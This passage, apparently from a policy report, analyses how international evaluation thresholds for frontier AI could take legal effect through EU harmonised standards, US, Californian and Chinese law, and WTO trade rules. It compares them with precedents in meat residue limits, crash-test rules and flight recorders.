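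The Commission also cannot simply replace the code with common specifications. Under Article 41, it may adopt them only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced an inadequate text. Without a request for general-purpose models, it cannot use this fallback. Article 56 separately lets the Commission set common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

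Common specifications have critics even where the Commission can use them. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), says they raise unresolved copyright questions and warns that adopting them before a wider reform could cause fragmentation. A common specification might also differ from the ISO standard that a country has adopted.

The Commission proposed that wider reform in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the reform would set clearer deadlines, give some legal weight to interim documents before the full standard is finished, and make it easier to use specifications from other organisations. The last two changes could suit frontier AI, where specialist bodies may have usable tests long before JTC 21 finishes a standard. The Commission expects the reform to cut the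 average time to develop a standard from six years to four, but Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. Even four years is a long time in this field, given that OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT four years before the proposal.

### Voluntary texts as part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was "part of the law of the Union", as quoted in johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*. An Irish builder had used crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The builder's contract with the supplier relied on an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the European text. The court said it could because, although private bodies had written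 the standard, the Commission had requested and cited it, and following it had legal consequences. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and the Irish courts could decide the contract dispute without applying the presumption of conformity.

Industry groups often blame the ruling for slower citations, because the Commission began to check drafts more closely once harmonised standards counted as EU law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the standards' legal status among the problems that led to the proposed reform. For the AI Act, officials observe JTC 21's meetings to catch problems early, though they do not write the standards.

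If standards are part of the law, people can reasonably expect to read them without paying. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, and it refused. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they formed part of EU law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024). The court left open whether copyright protects them.

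Many harmonised standards reproduce ISO and IEC texts, so free access to the European version can mean free access to the international one. ISO and IEC rely partly on sales of their standards, and in December 2024 they sued the Commission. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists their arguments, including that the Commission had failed to consult them and had not considered whether disclosure would harm international relations.

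Some EU laws refer directly to an ISO standard, without a harmonised European version. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged the ISO methods that EU law prescribes for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. According to *Is it really all about the money*, the court ruled that such standards bind the public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal, but that unpublished standards can still bind companies that have access to the official text through their national standards body.

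The court went further on 21 April 2026, ruling that people and organisations affected by an EU law must have free access to certain standards built into it, even if someone holds rights in them, and that the EU must bear the cost (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*). IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, adds that access must be general, effective and non-discriminatory, and that CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment. The October 2026 proposal would create public repositories for standards developed under EU law.

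Free access to standards would help small developers and outside researchers, but it causes a problem for evaluation thresholds. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test soon measures memory as much as ability. Some questions about dangerous viruses may also be hazardous to publish. The drafters of a standard with legal effect would probably have to describe the type of test and leave the questions with a body that keeps them secret, such as an AI safety institute. Product standards do not usually work this way. The EU court's rulings leave open whether a law could hold a company to a score on questions it is not allowed to see.

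### Standards in American, Californian and Chinese law

Federal agencies in the United States can make a private standard binding through *incorporation by reference*. The agency names the standard in a regulation, and if the Director of the Federal Register approves, the standard has the same legal effect as if the agency had printed it in full. Companies must then comply wherever the regulation requires it, whereas the EU's method lets them choose whether to follow the standard. An agency can use incorporation by reference to impose a frontier safety requirement only if Congress has given it authority over the subject.

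American law requires that the text be "reasonably available" to the people affected, but not necessarily free. Public.Resource.Org has also been in court there for posting incorporated standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that its non-commercial posting was fair use. The court did not decide whether standards lose their copyright once they have legal force, and neither did the EU court a few months later.

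California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a much lighter method. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Large frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not name any standard or require developers to follow one. A developer could probably meet this part of the law by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own procedures.

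The duty has more effect on a developer that commits to a standard, because the developer must then keep its published commitment. If its framework says it will apply a particular test at a particular threshold, failing to do so can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can later change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the duty is weak protection against a company that finds a threshold inconvenient.

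China has the most direct method. Its Standardization Law divides national standards into recommended ones, whose numbers begin with GB/T, and mandatory ones, whose numbers begin with GB. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. China's copy of ISO/IEC 42001 is a GB/T standard, so it is only recommended, while the electronics safety standard GB 4943.1-2022 is mandatory.

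China already has a mandatory AI standard, GB 45438-2025, which has been in force since September 2025 and prescribes how companies must label AI-generated content. It doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, but it shows that the government can give an AI standard full legal force without a separate decision like the EU's citation. If China's leaders accepted an international evaluation threshold, they could probably make it binding faster than the EU could. They could also modify it first or leave it as a recommendation.

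One international standard on frontier AI could therefore become a binding rule in China, an optional way to comply with the law in the EU and a topic for a developer's published policy in California. All three would meet the second condition in some sense, but a developer that wanted to depart from the threshold would face very different obstacles in each place.

### Fixed and latest editions

Legislators also have to decide what happens when a standard changes. A *dated* reference points to one edition, such as EN 18286:2026, and later revisions have no effect on the law until someone updates the reference. An *undated* reference always points to the latest edition.

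American rules that incorporate a standard by reference normally cite a specific dated edition. Legislators and companies know exactly what the rule contains, but the rule can become badly outdated. For decades, American workplace safety rules cited editions of ANSI standards from the 1960s. The EU also cites particular editions, though the Commission can replace an entry in the Official Journal without Parliament amending the law. When JTC 21 revises EN 18286, the Commission will have to assess the new edition and cite it before that edition gives any presumption of conformity. The same applies to the next edition of any standard for which JTC 21 postpones comments under the emergency measures.

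Undated references avoid this delay but give power to whoever revises the standard. For example, the main American law on medicines has since 1938 required many drugs to meet the standards of purity and strength in the United States Pharmacopeia, which a private non-profit organisation updates regularly. Lawyers in several countries object to undated references because they think a legislature should not let a private body change the law.

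Dated and undated references both carry serious risks for an evaluation threshold. Suppose a law cites the 2027 edition of a standard that sets the threshold at 40 correct answers. By 2029 every new model might score 95, and the test would no longer distinguish models that need ordinary filters from those that need much stronger safeguards. If the law cited the latest edition instead, the committee could replace the questions in time. But it could also raise the threshold to 60, which would relax the law without a parliamentary vote in every country with an undated reference.

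American toy safety law offers a compromise on how revisions to a standard become binding. Congress made ASTM F963, a private standard, mandatory in 2008. When the standards organisation ASTM revises it, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the agency decides within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. A similar rule for frontier AI would let new tests take effect within six months while allowing a regulator to block a weaker threshold. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge a new test within three months, and probably access to the models.

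## What trade law does when a country departs from an international standard

The third of the six conditions is that trade law discourages countries from departing from an international standard. Trade law mostly discourages rules stricter than the standard, because a country with such a rule may have to defend it in a dispute, while a country with no rule has nothing to defend. Even this pressure may not apply to frontier AI, because the main treaty covers goods, and developers mostly supply their models over a network.

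### What the agreement requires

The TBT Agreement binds every WTO member and covers all products, industrial and agricultural. Only governments can bring complaints under it, so an AI company that objects to a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to bring one. A panel, usually of three people, hears the case first. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020.

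Under Article 2.2, no technical regulation may restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The article lists national security, the prevention of deception, and the protection of health, safety and the environment, but other objectives can also qualify. The preamble recognises that countries may pursue their objectives "at the levels" they consider appropriate. A panel therefore accepts the level of protection a country has chosen and asks whether a less restrictive rule would achieve it.

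Article 2.4 requires countries to use relevant international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. It gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of good reasons to depart from them. China's wider gaps between live parts in equipment used at high altitude fit this description well. The duty also covers standards whose "completion is imminent", a phrase the agreement does not define. A country that passed an AI law while ISO members were voting on a final draft might already have to take the draft into account.

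Under Article 2.5, a government must explain a regulation that may significantly affect another member's trade if that member asks. The article also presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is "in accordance with" an international standard, which requires a closer match than using the standard as a basis. This presumption is no defence against other complaints, such as one under Article 2.1, which forbids governments to treat imports worse than similar products from home or from other countries.

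Under Article 2.3 of the WTO agreement, members must not keep a technical regulation once the circumstances that led to it no longer exist, or once a less restrictive rule could deal with the changed circumstances. A threshold tied to a test whose questions have leaked onto the internet might be open to challenge on this ground.

### Peru's sardines

The leading case on Article 2.4 is the WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2002), known as *EC–Sardines*. It concerned a 1989 European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for canned fish of one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru cans a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The international food standard for sardines, adopted in 1978, also reserved the plain name for the European species, but it let sellers call 20 others "X sardines", where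 X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. The European regulation did not allow even the name "Pacific sardines" for the Peruvian fish.

The European side argued that its regulation was based on the standard because it copied the part about *Sardina pilchardus*, and that the regulation did not deal with other species. The Appellate Body compared the second claim to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16. A government must use every part of a standard that is relevant to its rule. The Appellate Body declined to define "basis" in general, but it held that a standard cannot be the basis of a regulation that contradicts it.

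The panel had required Europe to prove that the standard was unsuitable for its aims, reasoning that a government knows its own objectives best. The Appellate Body reversed that decision and put the burden on Peru, the complaining country. Peru had to show both that Europe had not used the standard and that the standard would have been an effective and appropriate way to achieve Europe's aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition.

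Peru still won, because the EU's defence depended on its consumers taking "sardines" to mean only the European species, and the panel had found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states. In 2003 the EU changed its regulation to let other species be labelled "sardines" if their scientific names were included.

Europe argued unsuccessfully in the case that Article 2.4 could not apply to a regulation older than the agreement. A country that passes an AI law in 2027 may therefore have to reconsider it if ISO publishes a relevant standard in 2030. The Appellate Body also held that a text can count as a standard even if it was not approved by consensus, according to a summary by the United Nations environmental law portal InforMEA, so a government could not dismiss an ISO threshold solely because it had voted against it.

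### Tuna, dolphins and the meaning of "international"

The second major case, *US–Tuna II*, was about the "dolphin-safe" label on tuna. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some fleets chase and encircle the dolphins to catch the tuna, a method called "setting on dolphins". American law did not let sellers use the label for tuna caught this way. Mexico's fleet used the method under the controls of a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, whose own label allowed it if observers recorded no dead or seriously injured dolphins. Mexico argued that the treaty's definition of "dolphin-safe" was an international standard and that the United States should have used it.

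In *United States* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body treated US rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels as a technical regulation, although sellers could market tuna without the label, because the rules controlled every use of the term on tuna. A law that reserved the words "safe AI model" for products that passed a certain test could likewise come under the TBT Agreement, even if companies could still sell other models.

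The Appellate Body then had to decide what makes a standard international. The TBT Agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but it does not list approved organisations. In 2000 the TBT Committee, on which all WTO members sit, added six principles for writing international standards.

| Principle | What a standards body should do |
| --- | --- |
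| Transparency | Announce its work early, make drafts available and leave time for written comments |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Give all of them a meaningful chance to contribute, and favour no supplier, country or region |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory needs, markets and new science, and prefer performance requirements to design requirements |
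| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries to take part |

An earlier panel had called this decision a mere statement of policy. The Appellate Body instead treated it as a later agreement among WTO members that helps to interpret the treaty. It did not decide whether a standard written since then needs consensus.

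New countries could join the dolphin treaty only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. Mexico called this a formality but had not shown that a country that asked would automatically be invited. The treaty body was therefore not open enough to count as international, and the United States had no duty to use its definition.

Mexico also lost its claim under Article 2.2. It had proposed that the United States allow both labels, which would have restricted trade less. But some tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins would then have qualified as dolphin-safe, so the proposal would have protected dolphins less than the American rule did. Mexico won its discrimination claim because the United States was strict about the waters where Mexico fished and lax about other fishing methods elsewhere that also killed dolphins. The United States revised the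 rule twice and eventually prevailed, ending what the US Trade Representative's office described as a ten-year effort.

*US–Tuna II* makes it hard for a closed group to write a standard that has force in trade law. An evaluation threshold agreed only among leading AI companies, or among governments that admit others by invitation, would probably not have that force, however good the science behind it. The same applies to standards written by the proposed bodies with limited membership.

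Under the ruling, new organisations can qualify more easily than closed ones. A body can qualify with a single standard, and standardisation need not be its main purpose. A new institute for frontier AI could pass the test if any WTO member's relevant body could join and many did. A closed group could also submit its draft to ISO, whose members would comment and vote on it. That would probably be enough, although a complaining or defending government could point out that the group had already made the important choices.

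Americans have long argued for a broad reading of "international standard". Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM, the organisation behind the American toy standard, stresses that a standard is international because of the process that produced it, not the name of the body. ASTM has an obvious interest in this view. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, comes close to adopting it, since it requires the parties to apply the six principles and no other criteria. If other countries accepted this reading, an AI threshold from an American organisation could count as international alongside one from SC 42, and a government could choose between them.

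### A stricter law, a looser law and no law

Suppose ISO publishes the invented virology threshold of 40 correct answers. One country then passes a law that requires filters at 30. A foreign developer has a model that scores 35, and its government complains to the WTO. If the TBT Agreement covers AI models at all, the dispute would probably go through these steps:

1. The panel decides whether the law is a technical regulation. It is mandatory and prescribes a feature of the product, so it probably is.
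2. The panel looks for a relevant international standard. ISO is open to national bodies from every country, and its text covers the same subject, so this step should be easy for the complaining government.
3. The two sides argue over whether the country used the standard as a basis. The complaining government says the law forbids what the standard allows, as in *EC–Sardines*. The country replies that it copied the questions and the scoring and changed one number. It adds that the food standard expressly permitted names like "Pacific sardines", while the ISO text says nothing in favour of releasing models without filters below 40. The case law does not settle this.
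4. If the panel finds that the standard was not the basis, the complaining government still has to prove that a threshold of 40 is effective and appropriate for the country's aim. If the country wants protection from models that are somewhat weaker than specialists, a threshold of 40 will miss some of them. The complaint would probably fail here.
5. Under Article 2.2, the law has no presumption in its favour, so the complaining government looks for a less restrictive alternative. Raising the threshold to 40 will not do, because that gives less protection. A better proposal is to let developers unlock sensitive answers for verified scientists instead of filtering them for everyone. If this protects the public equally well, the country could lose.
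6. The panel checks for discrimination. If the best domestic model happens to score 28 and officials cannot explain why they chose 30, the law is in trouble.

The burden of proof helps the stricter country at almost every step. The scale of the danger also helps, because the WTO Appellate Body held that panels must consider how grave the consequences would be if a country failed to achieve its aim, and the consequences of a deliberately caused epidemic would be very grave. The country would probably win if it treated all models alike and could explain its threshold. It would still need scientific evidence and trade lawyers, perhaps for years, and a small government might decide that the stricter threshold was not worth the effort.

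A country with no threshold faces none of these problems, because Article 2.4 begins "Where technical regulations are required" and each government decides whether it requires one. One country cannot use the article to complain that another has failed to regulate.

| National law | Position under Article 2.4 | Presumption under Article 2.5 | Chance of a complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters at 30 | Open to challenge, probably defensible | No | Highest |
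| Filters at 40 | Complies | Yes | Low |
| Filters at 60 | Open to challenge in theory | No | Very low |
| No rule | No duty arises | Not needed | Practically none |

A threshold of 60 departs further from the standard than a threshold of 30, but it burdens foreign developers less, so their governments have little reason to complain. If a government did complain and won, the country could comply by repealing its rule.

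Trade law thus does more to discourage rules stricter than an international standard than to raise weaker ones. It gives governments that want to regulate a reason to adopt the standard's threshold, which can make their rules more consistent. It does not push other countries to start regulating, and those are the countries that a campaign to spread frontier safety requirements most needs to reach. If ISO adopted a weak threshold, the TBT Agreement would make it slightly harder for countries to keep a strong one.

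### Goods, services and the conduct of companies

The hypothetical dispute assumed that a model is a product. The TBT Agreement covers only products and the processes and methods used to make them, according to a note to its definition of a standard. ISO's definition also includes services. A model installed in a car, a robot or a medical device is part of a product. But most people use frontier models over a network, so when a company in São Paulo sends a question to a model running in Virginia, only data crosses the border.

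Online access to an AI model that runs on its developer's servers looks like a service. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body applied the WTO's services agreement, GATS, to betting websites that served American customers from Antigua. Models that users download and run themselves are harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software sent over the internet is a good, a service or something else.

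GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4. Its Article VI requires members to develop rules that keep technical standards and licences for services from becoming unnecessary barriers. Until they have done so, a weaker test applies, and only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. The complaining government must show that the measure undermines the country's commitment, that it is unclear or more burdensome than necessary, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the country made the commitment. The last point would be easy to prove for commitments made in 1994, when nobody expected virology tests for chatbots.

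International standards play a very small role in this test. A panel takes account of standards from open international organisations only if the country that adopted the measure applies them. A country that ignores the ISO threshold would therefore face little legal risk from it. About 70 WTO members have since accepted additional rules on services, but on technical standards these do little more than encourage open and transparent drafting.

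Many frontier safety requirements may also fall outside the definition of a technical regulation, which has to lay down the characteristics of a product or the related methods of making it. A duty to filter answers about viruses fits this definition fairly well, but duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents or protect whistleblowers concern the company rather than the product. In 2014 the Appellate Body reversed a finding that the EU's ban on seal products laid down product characteristics, because the ban depended mainly on who had hunted the seals and why. A panel might treat rules about a developer's organisation in the same way.

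Testing requirements could come under the agreement's separate rules on conformity assessment. Under Article 5.4, governments that require proof of conformity must use relevant international guides as a basis for their procedures. They can depart from those guides for national security reasons, an exception that would be useful for tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The TBT Agreement therefore applies much more readily to an AI model inside a machine than to a frontier model on a server. It also applies more readily to an evaluation threshold than to most other frontier safety requirements. A government could still choose to treat its AI law as a technical regulation, as the EU has partly done.

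### When a government invokes national security

A government can also try to avoid trade rules by invoking national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations. These include supplying the armed forces and responding to a war or "other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar article. The TBT Agreement mentions essential security in its preamble but has no security exception of its own, and it is unsettled whether the GATT exception applies to it.

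In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that when a government invokes national security, panels can check whether there really is a war or emergency, though the government then has wide discretion over its response. In 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. The United States maintains that each country is the sole judge of its own security.

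Some rules on frontier models may well qualify for the security exception. A rule on models supplied to the armed forces has a good claim to it. A general fear that someone may misuse a commercial model probably does not amount to an emergency between states, but a government could make a stronger case during a serious conflict with the developer's home country.

The United States has already used security law against a frontier developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. An ISO standard would have changed little, because complying with one does not exempt a company from export controls. If another country had complained, the US government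 would almost certainly have called the matter one of national security and refused to let a panel judge it.

A country with a strict import rule has less need for the exception, because Article 2.2 already counts national security and human safety as legitimate objectives. It can defend a virology threshold on those grounds. The exception matters more to governments that want to ban a foreign model outright or treat one country's developers worse than another's.

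### Rulings without an Appellate Body

A panel's report binds the parties only when WTO members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic unless one side appeals, in which case it has to wait for the appeal to finish. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years. The body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the case by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

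On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States refused again. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It therefore objects in part to the kind of judicial interpretation on which the current reading of Article 2.4 depends.

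Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Arbitrators reviewed a panel's findings this way in *Colombia*, a WTO dispute with the EU over duties on frozen fries. The EU, China, Japan and Britain take part, so a dispute between the EU and China over an AI threshold could still end in a binding decision. The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, does not take part, so a losing government could block a binding decision in the most likely disputes over frontier AI.

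Another weakness is that disputes can take years. *EC–Sardines* took only 14 months from the creation of the panel to the Appellate Body's report, but *US–Tuna II* lasted about a decade. A country that loses normally has to change its rule but doesn't have to compensate anyone for past losses. A developer whose model is at the frontier for less than a year would therefore gain almost nothing from a successful complaint, though it might help with later models.

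Governments can also use tariffs to put pressure on each other. Brazil's request at the November meeting concerned duties of 25 and 12.5 percent that the United States imposed after two investigations under Section 301, a US trade law. The United States said the investigations dealt with Brazilian policies that harm it. A government considering a strict AI threshold may worry more about such tariffs than about Article 2.4, and it could still face them if it copied an ISO standard word for word.

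### Notifications and digital trade agreements

Much of the TBT Agreement's everyday influence comes through the TBT Committee rather than litigation. Under Article 2.9, a government must notify other members of a planned technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the regulation departs from one. Other members then normally have at least 60 days to comment, and they can raise "specific trade concerns" in the committee. The committee discussed 79 of these on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

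The EU notified its draft AI Act under the TBT Agreement in November 2021, which suggests that it regards at least part of the Act as a technical regulation for products. But governments sometimes notify a measure out of caution, and that draft did not yet contain the duties for general-purpose models, so the notification is weak evidence that the agreement covers those duties. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper that covers AI notifications and trade concerns, still treats the agreement's application to AI as a source of legal problems for the WTO.

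The committee has begun to discuss AI. One of its eight thematic sessions in 2025 covered emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, as Business and Maritime West Africa reported. These meetings could help with frontier AI because they don't require a ruling or a settled answer on goods and services. An official who has to explain to 20 other governments why a threshold is 30 and not 40 may reconsider it, or may persuade some of them to lower theirs.

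Newer trade agreements deal with AI directly, but their commitments are weak. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement has been in force among Chile, New Zealand and Singapore since 2021, and South Korea joined in 2024. Its members agree to "endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI, taking account of internationally recognised principles. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and Britain, also in force, have similar clauses on cooperation. None of these agreements obliges a country to adopt a particular standard, and it would be hard to prove that a government had breached a commitment to "endeavour". The European Parliament's resolution on AI and EU trade, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (20 May 2026), is not binding.

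The strictest digital trade clauses may limit how governments can oversee AI. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of letting a company from another member country sell the program. Regulators may still demand access for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, count as source code or as such an algorithm. If they do, a law requiring every foreign developer to hand over its weights for testing before release could breach the agreement, even if an ISO standard recommended that test.

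## Numerical safety limits that crossed borders in other fields

An evaluation threshold would be a number paired with a test, and governments have agreed on such numbers for decades. *AI risk thresholds*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, argues that AI should follow food safety, aviation and nuclear power, where it says countries define risk thresholds internationally and national regulators apply them. Many countries do share limits on drug residues in meat, head injuries in crash tests, the capacity of flight recorders and the capital of banks, but in each case at least one large market has rejected, ignored, delayed or weakened the limit.

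### Ractopamine in meat

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food standards body, limits how much of the drug may remain in meat: 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney (UN News, 2012).

Codex gets its scientific advice from the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent experts, as WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* explains. The experts first work out how much of a drug a person can safely eat every day for life. For ractopamine, they started from a dose that had no effect on volunteers, 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, divided it by a safety factor of 50 and rounded down to 1. Someone who weighs 60 kilograms can therefore safely eat 60 micrograms a day. The experts then check the residue limits against a diet deliberately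 high in meat, with 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney a day. Meat at the limits would supply 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms of the drug, which leaves a wide margin even after allowing for the substances it breaks down into.

Measuring the residue is relatively easy because an importing country can test a sample from a shipment in its own laboratory, without help from the farm or the exporting government.

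Countries disagreed about whether the limit was safe and whether farmers should use such drugs at all. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2009 that the human study, with only six volunteers, was too weak to support a safe daily intake. In 2011 Codex failed to reach consensus, and the US Trade Representative's office complained of "political considerations". Codex put the limits to a vote the next year. The head of the American feed industry's association, in All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012), said it was only the third vote in the body's 49 years. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed. They would also have failed under ISO's double majority rule, because 49 percent of the votes were against them.

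The result was a victory for the United States, Brazil and Canada, whose meat exporters wanted access to countries that banned the drug, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. Under the WTO's food safety agreement, governments with rules stricter than Codex's are expected to justify them scientifically, so Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012) predicted that exporters would find it easier to challenge bans.

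The EU and China both kept their bans on ractopamine, and no exporter has won a WTO ruling against either. EU agriculture ministers deplored the Codex vote that October and stressed that EU law forbids both the use of growth promoters and imports of meat from treated animals, as Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported. In 2019 two of the largest American meat companies, Tyson and JBS USA, stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine so that they could sell more pork to China. Taiwan accepted the Codex limit for beef muscle in 2012 and for pork from 2021, after years of American pressure. Trade leverage probably explains these changes better than the Codex vote does, since Taiwan adopted the limit under American pressure while American companies gave up the drug to sell to China.

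Codex has no inspectors, and in 2005 it dropped its procedure for governments to declare which standards they accepted, so nobody can give a reliable figure for how many countries apply the ractopamine limits. An AI threshold that passed by a similar margin could likewise remain an official standard but have little influence on the governments that voted against it.

### Head injuries in crash tests

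Governments that apply the UN's vehicle rules have to accept each other's test results, which Codex does not require. The rules come from a 1958 agreement on vehicles and their parts, whose current text is a revision (United Nations, 2016). One of them, Regulation 94, protects people in frontal collisions. In its test, a car hits a deformable barrier at 56 kilometres an hour with 40 percent of its width, and instruments in the dummies record the forces on their bodies.

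The limit for the head is a score of 1,000, calculated as follows:

score = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

The duration is in seconds and the acceleration is in multiples of gravity (*g*). The laboratory uses whichever stretch of the recording, up to 36 thousandths of a second, gives the highest score. If the head decelerates at a steady 60 *g* for 36 thousandths of a second, the score is 0.036 × 60^2.5, or about 1,004, and the car fails. At 50 *g* the score is about 636. Reducing the deceleration by a sixth lowers the score by more than a third because the formula gives extra weight to severe blows, which do disproportionate damage.

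A numerical limit means little without instructions for measuring it. *UN R094* has separate annexes on the test procedure, the head-injury calculation and dummy placement. The 1958 Agreement requires every regulation to include its test methods, so a country that adopts the limit under the agreement cannot let its own laboratories decide how to measure it.

A committee of all the parties writes the regulations. A new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so among 60 parties, 13 objections would stop it. A country that objects or prefers not to take part does not have to apply the regulation. It can join later, and a country that has joined can leave with a year's notice. The UN's treaty record lists 36 parties for Regulation 94.

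Countries that apply a regulation must accept each other's approvals "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". If Britain's authority approves a car under Regulation 94, Japan has to accept the result. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* advertises British approvals as valid in every other country that applies the regulation. Countries may also keep their own national rules as an alternative, so they give up less by joining. CFG suggests similar mutual recognition for AI, with countries admitting models that another country with adequate laws has declared low-risk.

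Mutual recognition gives governments with a car industry a strong incentive to join the system. A manufacturer inside it can test once and sell in dozens of countries, while one from outside may have to test again. *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), from the carmakers' association OICA, describes easier trade as the aim of mutual recognition.

If a country finds that approved cars do not meet the regulation, it tells the authority that approved them. That authority normally has three months to get the fault corrected and must withdraw the approval if it fails. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime. There is no regular audit comparable to aviation's, so the evidence on compliance consists mostly of complaints. European tyre makers told the UN's vehicle forum about requirements imposed on top of UN approvals, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle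 rules. Other industry groups shared the concern but said their members had not encountered the problem. In March 2025 the forum's chair was still reminding governments of their duty to recognise approvals.

Mutual recognition also spreads mistakes. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and other countries relied on those approvals. Regulators in the United States, which is outside the 1958 Agreement, exposed the fraud in 2015 after researchers had measured exhaust on the road. A separate national system can therefore provide a useful second check, although it makes trade harder.

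American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government buys and tests some of them. The main American crash standard also uses a head-injury score with the same formula, but its limit is 700 over at most 15 thousandths of a second, and in its test the full width of the car hits a rigid wall. One cannot tell from the numbers alone whether 700 is stricter than 1,000. In 1998 the United States joined a parallel agreement under which countries write shared technical rules but need not accept each other's approvals. In August 2025, more than 60 years after Europeans set up the UN system, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards.

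A country can also adopt the test in a UN regulation without its approval system, as Australia did. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 73/00 Offset Frontal Impact Occupant Protection* (2005) follows the layout of the UN regulation, including its annexes on dummies and barriers, but marks the parts on approval authorities and approval marks "Not Applicable". In December 2024, Australia began to apply more UN regulations directly.

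### Flight recorders and notified differences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, adopts aviation standards and publishes them as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state may depart from a standard but must notify ICAO that its own rules or practices differ. The rule for modified ISO standards is similar, but in aviation the duty to disclose comes from a treaty.

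In 2016 ICAO adopted a standard for cockpit voice recorders, which pick up pilots' conversations and other sounds on the flight deck. Commercial aircraft built after 1 January 2021 with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms must have recorders that keep the last 25 hours of sound. Anyone can verify compliance by checking whether a recorder holds that much.

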